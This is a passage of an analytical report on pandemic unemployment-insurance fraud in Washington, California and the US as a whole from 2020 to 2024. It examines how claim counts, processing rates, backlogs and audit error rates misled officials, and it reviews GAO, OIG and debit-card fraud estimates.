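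The main audit is inconsistent about the dates. It places the $570 million in "the weeks of May 9 and 16", but another passage cites the department's internal auditors, who put most of the known fraud in the weeks of 16 and 23 May. All three dates were Saturdays, so they probably mark the ends of weeks. In the fraud report, suspect claims peak in the week that began on 10 May, the only week included in all these accounts. The main audit also dates the payment halt to 14 May in one place and 12 May in another. News reports from the time support 14 May for the announcement, though the hold itself may have started earlier that week.

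### Claims as need, payments as success

The department issued a press release about its claims every week, so there is a good record of what it thought the numbers meant.

In early April, the Employment Security Department took the rise in claims as a sign of hardship and of compliance with the stay-at-home order. In its *Initial unemployment insurance claims for week of March 22* (2020), LeVine said that people were "abiding by" the order and that businesses and workers were "hurting like never before". Two weeks later, in *Initial unemployment insurance claims for week of April 5-11, 2020* (2020), the department predicted another surge once PUA opened. The surge came, and in *Initial unemployment insurance claims for week of April 19-25, 2020* (2020), LeVine called it the "tsunami of claims we have been preparing for".

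That prediction was correct, and it gave people a ready, innocent explanation for any further rise in claims. An alarm on the total number of claims would therefore have been of little use.

The department treated payments differently. LeVine called the $988 million it paid in the week of 19 to 25 April by far the largest week of benefits in the state's history, and said her staff were "humbled and grateful" to deliver it. The Employment Security Department's *Initial unemployment insurance claims for week of May 3-9, 2020* (2020) was due out on 14 May, the day of the Secret Service alert. In it, LeVine said the department was "incredibly proud" to have paid out nearly $2.9 billion, and she did not mention fraud. A week later, in *Initial unemployment insurance claims for week of May 10-16, 2020* (2020), she said it had been "very successful" in getting money to people quickly, while the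 department acknowledged that fraud had inflated some of the latest claims.

So the department read the claims as need and the payments as success, but it was not complacent. In the Employment Security Department's *Initial unemployment insurance claims for week of April 26-May 2, 2020* (2020), LeVine said that about 57,000 people were still waiting because of problems with their claims, and that paying them was the agency's top priority. Newspapers were criticising the department for being slow, and the pressure to pay faster came mainly from people who had not received anything. The releases reported claims and dollars but not the average time to a first payment, so they show no sign that anyone celebrated its fall to nine days.

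### What the weekly figures contained

The same releases broke down new claims by industry and age, and these details changed abruptly in May.

| Week in 2020 | New regular claims | Claims from education | Share from people aged 45 to 54 | Benefits paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April to 2 May | 100,762 | 4,260 | 20% | $639 million |
| 3 to 9 May | 109,425 | 10,165 | 27% | $767 million |
| 10 to 16 May | 138,733 | 16,924 | 31% | $1.01 billion |
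| 17 to 23 May | 48,445 | 3,109 | 22% | $495 million |

The total number of new regular claims in the worst week of the fraud was unremarkable, about the same as in the week of 19 to 25 April and far lower than in late March. But claims from education quadrupled in two weeks, and the share from people aged 45 to 54 rose by half. In the week of 10 to 16 May, half of all new regular claims were from people listed in management occupations. A week later, with new controls in place, claims from managers fell by 83 percent and those from education by 82 percent, according to the Employment Security Department's *Initial unemployment insurance claims for week of May 17-23, 2020* (2020). LeVine called the overall drop "a strong signal" that the measures were working. The drop is also good evidence that many of the earlier claims were false, since real layoffs of teachers and managers would be unlikely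 to stop so suddenly.

Other states also offered a rough comparison. Brunner points out that new claims were falling in most of the country in early May while Washington's were rising, including in technology and finance, where few employers had announced layoffs. Workers in those industries earn high salaries, so a claim in their names brings a larger benefit. Other states were not a proper control group, because they had different industries and lockdowns, and fraudsters were also attacking some of them. But they faced the same pandemic under the same federal programmes, so the difference was a reason to investigate.

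This is much easier to see in hindsight. Schools had closed, so a rise in claims from education had an obvious explanation, and Makings was only beginning to question the state's claims data on 26 May (*Recapping last week*, 2020). An analyst would also have needed the figures for 3 to 9 May to notice the change, leaving less than a week before the department stopped payments on its own. But the department lost an average of about $40 million a day during the two worst weeks, so three days' warning might have saved more than $100 million, far more than an analyst's salary.

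### The dispute over the total

In April 2021 the auditor's fraud report put the known loss for 2020 at $647 million and added $460 million in "questionable" claims, for a total of $1.1 billion. The department largely accepted the first figure but called the total a "gross mischaracterization".

Its main objection was that the questionable claims were only those the software had flagged. Some belonged to honest people who had sent their documents late, and the department had already investigated and denied others. The category also changed from day to day. Questionable impostor claims totaled $458 million when the department ran the data on 6 March 2021 and about $222 million when it ran them again on 8 April. In a public statement, the Employment Security Department (2021) added that it had re-examined more than $200 million of these claims without confirming any fraudulent payments. It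 also complained that the auditor had not let it check a draft.

The Washington State Auditor replied that the report kept the known and questionable amounts separate, and stood by both. The auditor also complained that the department had needed to build new reports to answer basic questions about its losses, that a revised report unexpectedly omitted some earlier data, and that the final version had no dates, so investigators could not tell whether it covered every claim from the period.

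The department has the better argument about the $460 million. A flag is only a reason to investigate a claim, and about half of the amount flagged as impostor claims was removed from that category within five weeks. The *Accountability Audit Report* (2021) also carelessly describes the $460 million as "paid in questionable unemployment claims" without explaining that many of the claims might be genuine.

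The department's argument that impostor fraud almost stopped after May 2020 is less convincing. It cites the main audit, which found no significant payments to fraudsters after the May wave, but that audit relied on the fraud the department had detected. The department improved its software many times during 2020 but did not run earlier claims through the new versions, and managers told the auditor they had no easy way to do so. The $647 million is therefore best understood as a minimum.

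The department also pointed out, correctly, that impostors took less than 5 percent of the benefits it paid in 2020, but the losses were not spread evenly over the year. If the main audit's dates are right, about a third of the money the department paid in the two weeks to 16 May went to impostors. By March 2021 the department had recovered $370 million, mostly because banks had sent payments back, for example when the name on a payment did not match the name on the account.

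The department and the auditor both based their figures on claims that a program, an investigator or a victim had already flagged. Neither audited a random sample, though even a few hundred claims would have been enough to estimate the fraud that nobody had noticed.

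## Summer 2020 to January 2021: misleading claim counts in California and nationally

Each week in 2020, the US Department of Labor published a figure that it presented as the number of people claiming unemployment benefits. In June the figure reached 33 million, almost three times the previous record, according to Weidinger and Simon. But it counted weeks claimed, not people, and it mixed recent job losses with old paperwork and fraud. Many readers took it as a measure of need, while those who knew its faults could dismiss unusual changes as noise. California's agency suspected fraud during a surge, but its checks mostly delayed honest claimants.

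### A count of weeks, presented as people

To keep receiving benefits, a person must regularly certify that they are still out of work, and each certified week counts as one continued claim. Normally, nearly everyone claims only the latest week or two, so the number of weeks claimed closely approximates the number of people. This was not true in 2020 because people whose claims had been stuck in a backlog claimed many past weeks at once, as GAO (2020) explained that November.

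Suppose 100,000 people claim one week of benefits each, and a state then approves 10,000 delayed applicants who each claim 20 past weeks. The number of people rises by 10 percent, but the claim count triples to 300,000.

Backdated PUA claims made the problem worse. An Arkansas official pointed out that someone who applied in late June could claim 21 weeks and be counted 21 times in the state's total (Bloomberg, *U.S. Jobless-Claims Figures Inflated by States' Backlog-Clearing*, 2020). Pennsylvania had 30 percent more PUA claims than regular ones, which at face value meant that more freelancers than employees were out of work.

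Early explanations for the high claim counts mostly did not involve fraud. In early June the national PUA total was 10.7 million, about twice what the Congressional Budget Office had projected for the whole programme, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jobless Claims for Gig Workers Soar to 36% of Overall Filings*. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, used the claims as evidence of need in *Congress has failed to extend additional unemployment benefits*. By the end of June, Bloomberg had traced much of the excess to backlogs and backdating, and had mentioned fraud in a few states. An Idaho official expected the figures to look more normal within weeks.

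The national count could also fall because a state's figures were missing. In July the Department of Labor reported that claims in all programmes had dropped by about 200,000 in the week ending 4 July. Arizona, which by August considered most of its PUA claims fraudulent, had sent no PUA figures for that week, after reporting almost 2.3 million claims the week before. If it had reported the same number again, the national total would have risen by about 2.1 million. GAO used this example to show that the department was comparing different groups of states from one week to the next. An alarm on the national total, whether one-sided or two-sided, would have registered only a small decline that looked like good news.

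The count of new claims for regular benefits had a similar flaw. In one week in September, California received 46,062 applications but processed 230,225, and the larger number went into the national report, according to Bloomberg's *California Says Fraud Inflated Jobless Claims in Recent Weeks* (2020). A state that worked through its backlog faster would therefore seem to have more layoffs.

The department had warned that its totals might include backdated claims, as a document published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats notes. It still presented the totals as counts of people, and agreed to change the wording only after GAO's review.

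### How many claims could have been genuine?

Comparing a count with the size of the population it is drawn from can show that the count is too high before anyone knows why. PUA was mainly for self-employed and gig workers, so the number of people claiming it should not exceed the number of those workers. When Colorado opened the programme in April 2020, roughly 370,000 people there became eligible, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Gig workers frustrated with vague error messages as Colorado expands unemployment system* (2020). That was about 12 percent of the state's labour force.

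If the share was similar in Arizona, about 420,000 workers there could have qualified. Yet the Economic Policy Institute's *New and cumulative Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claims by state* (2020) listed 894,313 PUA claims in Arizona in early June, equal to a quarter of the state's labour force, and the 2.3 million claims reported later that month were equal to almost two thirds. (The institute's table for mid-July lists zero PUA claims for Arizona.) Richardson and Pahlka (2020) noted in their review of California's agency, *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations*, that Arizona said in August that almost 900,000 of about a million PUA claims were fraudulent.

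California failed the check too, though partly for a different reason. In September, federal figures put the number of Californians claiming PUA each week at more than 6 million, while the state's own count was below 2 million. California Policy Lab's *New Analysis* (2020) calculated that about 3.5 million people in the state had received benefits across all programmes for the week ending 15 August. The federal figure therefore could not have been a count of people, however much fraud there was.

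By June 2021, Colorado had sent 2.1 million claims to ID.me, a company that checks identities online. ID.me had verified only 12.7 percent of them, according to Axios' *States' weekly Pandemic Unemployment Assistance initial claims* (2021), but some honest people fail identity checks or give up on them. The 2.1 million claims were more than five times the number of workers who had become eligible for PUA, though the count may include regular claims.

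ProPublica's *How Unemployment Insurance Fraud Exploded During the Pandemic* compared new claims in all programmes, not only PUA, with the size of the labour force. From March to December 2020, there were more claims than workers in Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Nevada and Rhode Island. Nationally, claims equalled 68 percent of the labour force, although only about 23 percent of workers were unemployed or underemployed at the worst point.

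ProPublica pointed out that someone who loses two jobs in a year can honestly file twice. The California researchers found 7.5 million people behind 10.6 million claims, or about 1.4 claims each. If that ratio roughly held in ProPublica's five states, more than 70 percent of the workers in each would still have applied within ten months, which is hard to believe.

None of these comparisons identifies the cause of an impossible number. Repeated weeks explain much of California's impossible count, while in Arizona most of the claims were false. A state would need to correct for repeated weeks before it could measure how many claims were false.

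### California's August surge

New claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in California more than doubled in the last two weeks of August 2020, according to the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance. The week ending 29 August had the most new claims since the programme began. The National Interest's *Billions of Dollars Waster?* cites federal data showing that continued PUA claims in the state rose 127 percent in two weeks, to nearly 7 million in the week ending 22 August. The National Interest's *California's Dramatic Rise in Pandemic Unemployment Claims Explained* reports that California accounted for all of a 33 percent national rise over two weeks, while PUA claims fell in the rest of the country.

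The California Policy Lab worked with EDD statisticians to separate the causes. They found that the average PUA claimant had certified for about four weeks of benefits in June but more than eight by late summer, mostly because new claimants were claiming benefits retroactively to the spring. The researchers then counted the people paid for each week of unemployment, regardless of when the payment went out, and found that this number was falling while the published count rose sharply.

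Some details resembled Washington's in May. New claimants were older and better educated than in July, and the education sector's share of claims was the highest since the spring. The researchers thought the rise in education claims could be innocent, since some school staff had returned after the summer to find their jobs gone. Regular claimants also shifted towards older and more educated people, though less strongly, and the researchers thought this might mean that workers in more stable jobs were now losing them.

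In their data, people on regular benefits were about five times as likely as PUA recipients to stop claiming in any given week. This pattern also fits both explanations, because a musician whose venues are closed may keep claiming for months, and so will an impostor, who has no job to go back to.

When PUA claims reached almost 120,000 a day on 31 August and 1 September, EDD's leaders asked for help with what they thought might be an attack. A spokesperson said publicly that fraud probably accounted for a big part of the rise. In early September the department stopped paying backdated weeks automatically and made claimants request them separately. Weekly PUA applications fell 72 percent, from more than 524,000 to 145,790.

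Other states had similar drops. In New York, weekly PUA claims fell by 92 percent after new fraud controls in March 2021, according to Axios. Stricter rules also discourage some honest applicants, but they probably didn't account for most of such sudden drops. Axios also reports that California's claims fell to 14,843 in the week ending 3 October, but this is weaker evidence because the state had suspended new applications for two weeks at about that time.

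California's surge is a poor example of people mistaking fraud for good news, because claims rose steeply enough to alarm EDD within about two weeks. The surge stood out more than the May attack on Washington because it came five months into the pandemic, when new regular claims had been falling. EDD had more trouble telling which claims were false.

### 804 impostors among 183,167 cases

On 29 July, before the surge, Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed a "strike team" to fix the claim delays at EDD, not to investigate fraud. Yolanda Richardson, the head of the state's Government Operations Agency, led it with Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, a group that works on government technology.

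In the week ending 22 August, EDD received about 60,000 online claims a day. Its software decided 60 percent of them automatically and sent the other 24,000 to staff, who had never managed more than 2,400 a day. Most went to staff because of a doubt about the claimant's identity, which could be as trivial as a middle initial on the form that was missing from the Social Security record.

Richardson and Pahlka looked at 183,167 identity cases from May, June and July. Reviewers had judged only 804 of them to be impostors, which is 0.44 percent. (The report misprints this as .04 percent, and then halves it and applies it to 1.38 million claims sent to staff. That would mean fewer than 300 impostors. The same calculation with the correct percentage gives about 3,000.)

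They halved the figure because 53 percent of the people who appealed EDD's identity decisions won. This reduction is probably too large, because the cases that reached appeal were not typical. An honest claimant has a good reason to appeal, while an impostor would usually move on to another stolen name.

Even the correct rate is a poor measure of fraud among the claims that EDD approved automatically. The software looked for mismatches, and honest people cause many of those when they change their surnames, use nicknames or make typing errors. An impostor with a complete stolen record can copy every detail exactly. Richardson and Pahlka wrote that anyone with another person's Social Security number could easily pass the automatic check, and that the frauds then in the news, such as claims in prisoners' names, had gone through it.

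A low rate among flagged claims might therefore mean that fraud was rare, or that the flags were picking out the wrong people. Reviewers could have told which was true by checking a random sample of the claims that had passed. In April 2020 the Department of Labor had reminded states to guard against fraud in PUA, giving a random audit as an example.

The 804 also includes only confirmed impostors, and many claimants never answered EDD's requests for documents. EDD staff thought the people who didn't answer were frauds. But the strike team found unopened mail in field offices and 7,695 cases where the address was too long for the database, so some of these people had probably replied or never received a letter. By late December, EDD had failed to confirm the claimant's identity on 2.2 million claims, or 24 percent of those filed since late March. The share of apparent fraud could therefore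 be below 1 percent or close to a quarter, depending largely on whether claimants who didn't answer were counted as frauds.

### How false claims can improve a processing rate

The strike team wanted EDD to raise the share of claims it decided automatically from about 60 percent to 94 percent. This was reasonable because a claim sent to staff took at least three weeks. But the automatic share is a process metric, and fraudulent claims can raise it.

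In a hypothetical example with numbers close to California's, an agency receives 60,000 genuine claims a day and decides 60 percent of them automatically. It then also starts receiving 20,000 well-prepared false claims a day, and 95 percent of these pass the automatic check.

| Hypothetical claims per day | Genuine | False | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 60,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Decided automatically | 36,000 | 19,000 | 55,000 |
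| Sent to staff | 24,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Automatic share | 60% | 95% | 69% |

The share of claims processed automatically rises from 60 to about 69 percent, but no genuine claimant is better served. Some are worse off because staff have 1,000 more cases to handle each day. A manager might well credit the increase to better software.

In the example, the reported fraud rate would also be too low. A quarter of all claims are false, but only 4 percent of those sent to staff are. Even if reviewers caught every impostor they saw, they would report a fraud rate of 4 percent, while 35 percent of the automatically approved claims would be false.

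An agency can avoid the mistake by calculating the automatic share separately for each group, such as regular and PUA claims, or claimants with and without an earlier wage record. If the share is constant within each group and only the mix has changed, the service has not improved.

EDD's real automatic share rose from about 57 percent to more than 90 percent after it began using ID.me for new online claims in October. Much of this was a true improvement. Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024) found in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* that ID checks of this kind also reduced payments to suspicious debit cards by 27 percent across the states that adopted them. But two features of how the automatic share was calculated made the service look better than it was.

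The automatic share covered only online claims, so it excluded people who failed the ID.me check and had to file by phone or on paper. In the first eight weeks, this left out nearly 144,000 apparently legitimate claimants, about one in five. EDD had also relaxed some rules. If people applied for regular benefits without listing wages but said that COVID-19 had affected their work, the software could now file the claim under PUA without involving staff. This was faster for honest freelancers, but it moved claims with the least evidence into the programme with the weakest checks.

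Another process metric improved with even less benefit to the public, and it was misleading even without fraud. EDD reported how many calls its call centres answered. The number rose as it hired more people, but the new staff could do little except reset passwords. In the first week of August, one centre answered 167,443 calls, and Richardson and Pahlka calculated that it could have resolved at most 1.4 percent of them on the first call.

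### Useless flags and a missing stop

The strike team advised EDD to switch off the flags that mainly caught harmless mismatches, and to keep them off until ID.me was ready. EDD was reluctant because it thought the sheer number of claims was itself a sign of fraud. Richardson and Pahlka replied that the flags delayed hundreds of thousands of legitimate claims without stopping fraud, and criticised a culture in which fear of fraud outweighed everything else.

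EDD guessed correctly that many of the claims were false, but it had no evidence that these flags could find them. The strike team was right about the flags but expected the number of claims to stay high because of the state of the economy. Its report is dated 16 September, and the next day EDD announced the 72 percent fall in PUA applications.

Four months later, the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) criticised EDD for doing too little about fraud. The auditor calculated that EDD had paid $10.4 billion on about 597,000 claims for which it later could not confirm the claimant's identity. This was 9 percent of the $111 billion it paid from March to December 2020. Some of these claimants may have had honest reasons for not replying, so the $10.4 billion may not all have been fraud. But the figure leaves out false claims that no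 check had flagged, and the auditor expected it to grow.

EDD paid about $1 billion of that money after removing a safeguard. Normally, when the software flagged a claimant's identity as suspect, it stopped payments until staff had checked. In spring 2020, managers looking for ways to pay people faster began to waive this stop because they believed other safeguards would block the same claims. Those safeguards mostly blocked future payments and let backdated ones through. One person applied on 3 August and claimed to have been out of work since 2 February. EDD stopped the claim the same day, then waived the stop and paid almost $22,000 for the past 26 weeks, and it never confirmed the claimant's identity.

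EDD kept waiving the stops into August, and the waivers give some idea of how well the stops worked. It waived them on about 77,000 claims that it could never verify and another 93,000 that turned out to be genuine. So about 45 percent of the claims remained unverified, a hundred times the share that reviewers had judged to be impostors in the strike team's data. The two sets of claims are different, and an unverified claimant is not always an impostor, but some of EDD's identity checks still seem to have been useful.

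The amounts are consistent with this. Unverified claims paid about $13,000 each, compared with $5,300 for genuine ones, and impostors had an incentive to claim benefits for as many past weeks as possible.

EDD kept flags that delayed honest claimants over details as small as a middle initial, and for about four months it waived the stop that could have kept money from impostors. The strike team and the auditor emphasized different things, but both wanted EDD to measure each check and keep the ones that worked. State law already required regular reviews of this kind, but EDD could not show the auditor that it had done one since 2015.

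Other counter-metrics were available, but few people were reading them. The public sent EDD about 6,000 fraud reports in 2019 and as many as 1,800 in one day in September 2020. One employee handled these reports until July 2020, when the job became vacant, and the department answered fewer than 2 percent of those made online from April to October. EDD also compared claimants with employers' records and found 840,000 matches, cases in which someone was drawing benefits in the name of a person who seemed to have a job. Staff had worked through 113,000 of them by the end of November.

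The simplest check was to count the claims at each address. EDD did not do this until September, when it identified 26,000 suspicious addresses with 555,000 claims. More than 1,700 claims had come from one address. EDD blocked payments at 10,000 of the addresses and used the longer list only for information.

### 344,000 frozen cards

EDD paid benefits through debit cards issued by Bank of America, which could see how people used the cards. In September 2020, the bank sent EDD a list of more than 309,000 accounts it considered fraudulent. EDD agreed with the bank on 271,000 of them, added 73,000 of its own, and told the bank to freeze all 344,000. As in Washington, a bank noticed much of what the agency's checks had missed. Bank of America had already sent EDD lists of 66,000 accounts in July and 150,000 in early September, and the auditor found no sign that EDD had replied.

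Some of the frozen cards belonged to people who needed the money for food and bills. After complaints in early October, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze every account, without analyzing which ones were safe. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud. An outside consultant judged that 72,000 of the accounts, or about one in five, had a low risk of fraud, but the bank wanted EDD to verify each person first. By 10 December EDD had verified about 7,500.

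When a legislator asked who had ordered the freeze, EDD's director described it as part of the bank's fraud protection and did not mention the department's own instructions. According to the California State Auditor, EDD did not know how many accounts were frozen, so it had no systematic way to find the honest claimants among them.

A similar problem came up in January. ID.me had checked new applicants since October, but many people were already drawing benefits under the old rules. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* later listed the failure to apply a new control to existing claims as a key lesson of the programme. Around 1 January 2021, EDD reviewed nearly 10 million PUA claims and suspended 1.4 million as potentially fraudulent, apparently without telling the claimants first. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) suggested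 EDD could have given people three weeks to prove their identity before cutting them off. That would have been kinder to honest claimants, but impostors could have kept collecting for those three weeks.

### The backlog dashboards

From late September 2020, EDD published the size of its backlog on its website, and legislators used that figure to judge whether the agency was recovering. The backlog fell from a peak of 1.8 million claims to about 500,000 by mid-November, then rose to more than 800,000 by mid-January, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

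On 15 December, EDD's dashboards showed about 685,700 claims, which EDD described as belonging to people who were waiting for payment because it had not acted. In a companion report, the California State Auditor asked EDD to count only the claims it had to act on before it could pay someone, and the count was 17,500. About 346,000 of the others were waiting for claimants to certify that they were still eligible. Most of the rest needed work that was not holding up a payment, such as checking whether EDD had already paid someone too much.

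The strike team had recommended the broad definition with good reason. EDD used to measure how quickly it made the first payment, which missed people whose payments stopped later. The broader count was useful for planning staff time but misleading as a count of unpaid people. The published number made the agency look worse than it was, so the error was not an attempt to make the agency look better.

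The same definition could also produce false progress. In January 2021, EDD cut the time claimants had to send in their certifications to 30 days, from up to 120 in 2020. More than 250,000 claims then dropped out of the published backlog, although no one was paid as a result of the change.

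## 2021 to 2024: auditors estimate the fraud and dispute its causes

By May 2023, US states had recorded $5.3 billion of fraudulent unemployment payments since the start of the pandemic. That September, GAO estimated the real amount at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. If GAO was right, the states had recorded at most about 5 percent of the fraud.

The counts in Washington and California had mostly left out undetected fraud. Auditors tried to include it in the later estimates, so they had to examine payments that had looked normal at the time.

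### How GAO reached its estimate

GAO made its first estimate in December 2022. It applied the low end of the Department of Labor's 2021 estimated range for the fraud rate in regular unemployment insurance to pandemic spending, which gave a little over $60 billion. GAO warned that the method had inherent limits. The main one is probably that the rate came from the regular programme, in which an employer could dispute a claim, and did not measure fraud in PUA.

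For the 2023 estimate, GAO drew a sample of individual payments. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the department, searched the sample for signs of fraud. GAO later reported that one email address was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. GAO's staff then reviewed the sampled payments by hand. According to The Washington Times (2023), they counted a payment as fraudulent only if the recipient was dead or the payment showed several signs of fraud. To extend the estimate to all 53 programmes, GAO also used a statistical model of claims and economic conditions.

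Counting PUA properly seems to explain much of the increase from $60 billion. *Up to 135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calculates that PUA and its weekly supplements lost $51 billion to $86 billion, compared with $49 billion for all the other programmes. AEI treats this as a back-of-the-envelope figure.

The Department of Labor replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). Brent Parton, a senior department official, objected that GAO had relied too heavily on a small sample and said the result measured "fraud risk" rather than actual fraud. GAO answered that it had been cautious and might well have missed some fraud. Seto Bagdoyan, a GAO director, called the estimate "likely understated"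 in Federal News Network's *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*.

The complaint about sample size is the weaker part of the objection. A small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't push it upwards, and GAO's range already allows for the size of the sample. The distinction between fraud and fraud risk is more serious, because no court had ruled on most of these payments. Two honest people in a homeless shelter may share an address and a phone number, which could look like two signs of fraud, while a careful thief who uses a new email address and bank account for every claim may show none. GAO used several data sources and validity checks to account for this uncertainty, but acknowledged that the full extent of the fraud will probably never be known for certain.

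Two other estimates were close to GAO's. An OIG audit of four states put likely fraud at 13.8 percent of the benefits it examined, and a study of debit cards found that 11.3 percent of benefits went to suspicious cards. The OIG figure is only partly independent, since OIG also looked for the signs of fraud in GAO's sample. The debit-card study used different data, so it is better support for GAO's estimate.

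### Why the states recorded so little

The $5.3 billion must be far from complete. California alone announced $11 billion in confirmed fraud in 2021 and attributed 95 percent of it to PUA. Yet according to AEI's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Data Continue to Amaze*, federal data showed California identifying just $43 million in PUA overpayments. Colorado, with a labour force one-sixth the size, had identified 55 times as much.

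A reader who took these records at face value would conclude that PUA worked far better in California. The recovery rate, the share of identified overpayments that a state gets back, is another common measure and is misleading in the same way. California's rate was 18 percent and Colorado's was 2 percent, although Colorado recovered about seven times as much money. A state can have a high recovery rate if it identifies only the few overpayments that are easy to collect.

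States also had little financial reason to look harder for fraud. Pursuing old cases took staff time, and any money they recovered went back to the federal government, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). House Republicans proposed letting states keep 25 percent of the money they recovered.

The number of frauds an agency records depends on how much fraud there is and how much of it the agency finds. If one state has 1,000 false claims and finds 5 percent of them, it records 50 frauds. If another has 200 and finds half, it records 100, so it appears to have twice as much fraud even though it has one-fifth as much. A random audit avoids this problem because it checks claims whether or not anyone suspects them.

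### The random audits stop

The Department of Labor had run random audits for many years through a programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Each state normally reviews 360 to 480 paid claims a year, or about 24,000 nationally. Trained investigators check whether each sampled claim was paid correctly.

The department let states suspend these audits from 1 April to 30 June 2020 because their staff were overwhelmed. According to Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2022), the department therefore could not estimate how much money the states had misspent in the first three months of the pandemic programmes. Washington had its worst losses in those months.

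The official error rate for 2020 was 9.17 percent, the lowest in an 18-year range that the Department of Labor OIG gives as 9.17 to 13.03 percent. The department calculated the rate from the first three quarters of a year that began in July 2019, so it mostly described the period before the pandemic, and it left out payments under the CARES Act. The OIG said the rate complied with the law but did not represent the year's spending.

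The law required, among other things, an error rate below 10 percent. The Department of Labor OIG reported that the accounting firm KPMG, working on its behalf, found that the department had met all the requirements in the year of the fraud wave. The 9.17 percent was probably a fair estimate for the months it covered, and the auditors disclosed what was missing. But anyone who compared only the annual figures would have seen an improvement.

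When the audits resumed, the national error rate for July 2020 to June 2021 was 18.71 percent, about twice as high. The sample behind this figure still excluded PUA, which was a temporary programme. The Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information* explains that the regular audits cover only permanent programmes. The suspension made matters worse, but the audits would have missed the programme most exposed to fraud even without it.

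PUA needed a separate audit. The department submitted its plan in June 2022, nine months after the programme ended, and the White House budget office sent it back for more work that October. The result came out in August 2023. The sample covered 26 states, including the ten that spent the most on PUA, according to Department of Labor OIG's *The U.S. Department of Labor Did Not Meet the Requirements for Compliance* (2024).

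The department judged 18.53 percent of PUA spending improper and could not tell whether another 17.40 percent was proper. Together these made up 35.93 percent, or about $44 billion of the $121.2 billion in benefits. These figures exclude the $600 weekly supplements. They are not estimates of fraud, because "improper" also covers honest mistakes and underpayments.

Auditing so late made the payments in the unknown group harder to classify. States had often failed to collect or keep the documents needed to classify them, according to AEI's *Labor Department Report Finds Pandemic Unemployment Program Had a Staggering 36 Percent* (2023). An audit in summer 2020 would also have lacked some of these documents, since PUA applicants did not have to prove much, but investigators could at least have contacted people while their claims were active.

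### What 214 claims could show

A small audit can be useful. For its 2022 report, the OIG examined a random sample of 214 claimants in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan who received benefits between late March and September 2020. Its data analysts looked for warning signs, such as many claims from one address, and auditors then checked the case files and claims data from other states.

They judged that 25 of the 214 were likely fraudsters, who accounted for 22 of the 98 PUA claims but only 3 of the 116 regular claims. With 98 cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the true share for PUA could reasonably have been anywhere from 14 to 31 percent. Even this imprecise estimate would have been enough for officials to see in June 2020 that PUA had a far bigger problem than the 2.8 percent fraud rate these four states had averaged before the pandemic.

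| State | Likely fraud in the OIG sample, including PUA, March to September 2020 | Fraud in the regular random audits, without PUA, April 2020 to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 19.2% | 3.1% |
| Georgia | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Kentucky | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Michigan | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The figures for individual states are rough because they are based on an average of only about 50 claims per state. The gap in California is large enough to suggest that the regular audits missed most of the fraud there, but the gap in Kentucky could easily be due to chance.

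The OIG had subpoenaed claims data from every state, so it could see when one person had applied in several. A state auditor in 2020 would have lacked that data. The 25 likely fraudsters were connected to 603 claims in 24 states. A state that looked only at its own files might have classified some of the 25 as honest, although investigators could still have phoned the people named on the claims to ask whether they had applied.

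### Debit cards and identity checks

Khetan and colleagues examined what happened to the money after states paid it. They had records of 35 million debit card transactions from January 2019 to September 2021, and studied 84,310 cards that had each received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits. None of the records showed which cards belonged to fraudsters.

The researchers therefore used k-means clustering, a method that sorts items into groups without correct answers to learn from. It treats each card as a point whose position depends on features such as the amount of benefits and the share withdrawn as cash. It picks a centre for each group, assigns every card to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its cards, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

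They first separated the 23 percent of cards that had received unusually large benefits. Within that group, they looked for cards whose holders withdrew most of the money in cash, then divided those cards by the speed of withdrawal. The fast group took an average of 14 hours to withdraw cash after a payment. One suspicious card received more than $20,000 in a single day, and its holder withdrew over 80 percent of it in cash.

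The method put about half of the cards with large benefits in the ordinary group because their holders spent the money in normal ways. But someone without a bank account may withdraw benefits in cash straight away, as a thief would, and the method cannot distinguish the two with certainty.

If a surge in claims reflects genuine job losses, the number of claimants should rise when employment falls and drop as it recovers. In one check, the researchers compared the number of cards receiving benefits with each state's payroll employment, which comes from a survey of employers and is hard for identity thieves to distort. In 38 of 41 states, the number of suspicious cards followed employment less closely than the number of ordinary cards did.

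An agency could make a similar comparison while a programme is running. If claims keep rising for two months after employers start hiring again, need becomes a weaker explanation for the rise. The comparison works better over months than over days, and it would have shown little in April 2020 because real unemployment was also rising sharply.

To measure the effect of identity checks, the researchers compared 23 states that introduced them with states that had not. Their equation is, in simplified form:

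log(benefits paid) = β × (identity checks in force) + state effect + month effect

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Ohio and Texas, and the month effect accounts for national changes, such as an economic recovery. The remaining difference, β, is the estimated effect of the checks. For suspicious cards, β was −0.312, and since e^−0.312 is about 0.73, payments fell by 27 percent over six months. The number of suspicious cards that received benefits fell by 20 percent. Payments to ordinary cards did not fall significantly.

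This is good evidence that the checks stopped some fraud without greatly reducing payments to honest people overall. It is weaker evidence that the checks did no harm, because the study did not measure how long anyone waited, and California's experience suggests that identity checks can block many legitimate claimants. The people who struggle with an online identity check may also be the ones who rely on cash, in which case some of the 27 percent was money that honest people needed.

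The savings would also have been modest. Khetan and colleagues estimate that identity checks in every state from the start would have saved $9 billion, or about 3 percent of the $289.7 billion in regular and PUA benefits. Nearly three-quarters of the payments to suspicious cards would still have been made.

### Three explanations for the losses

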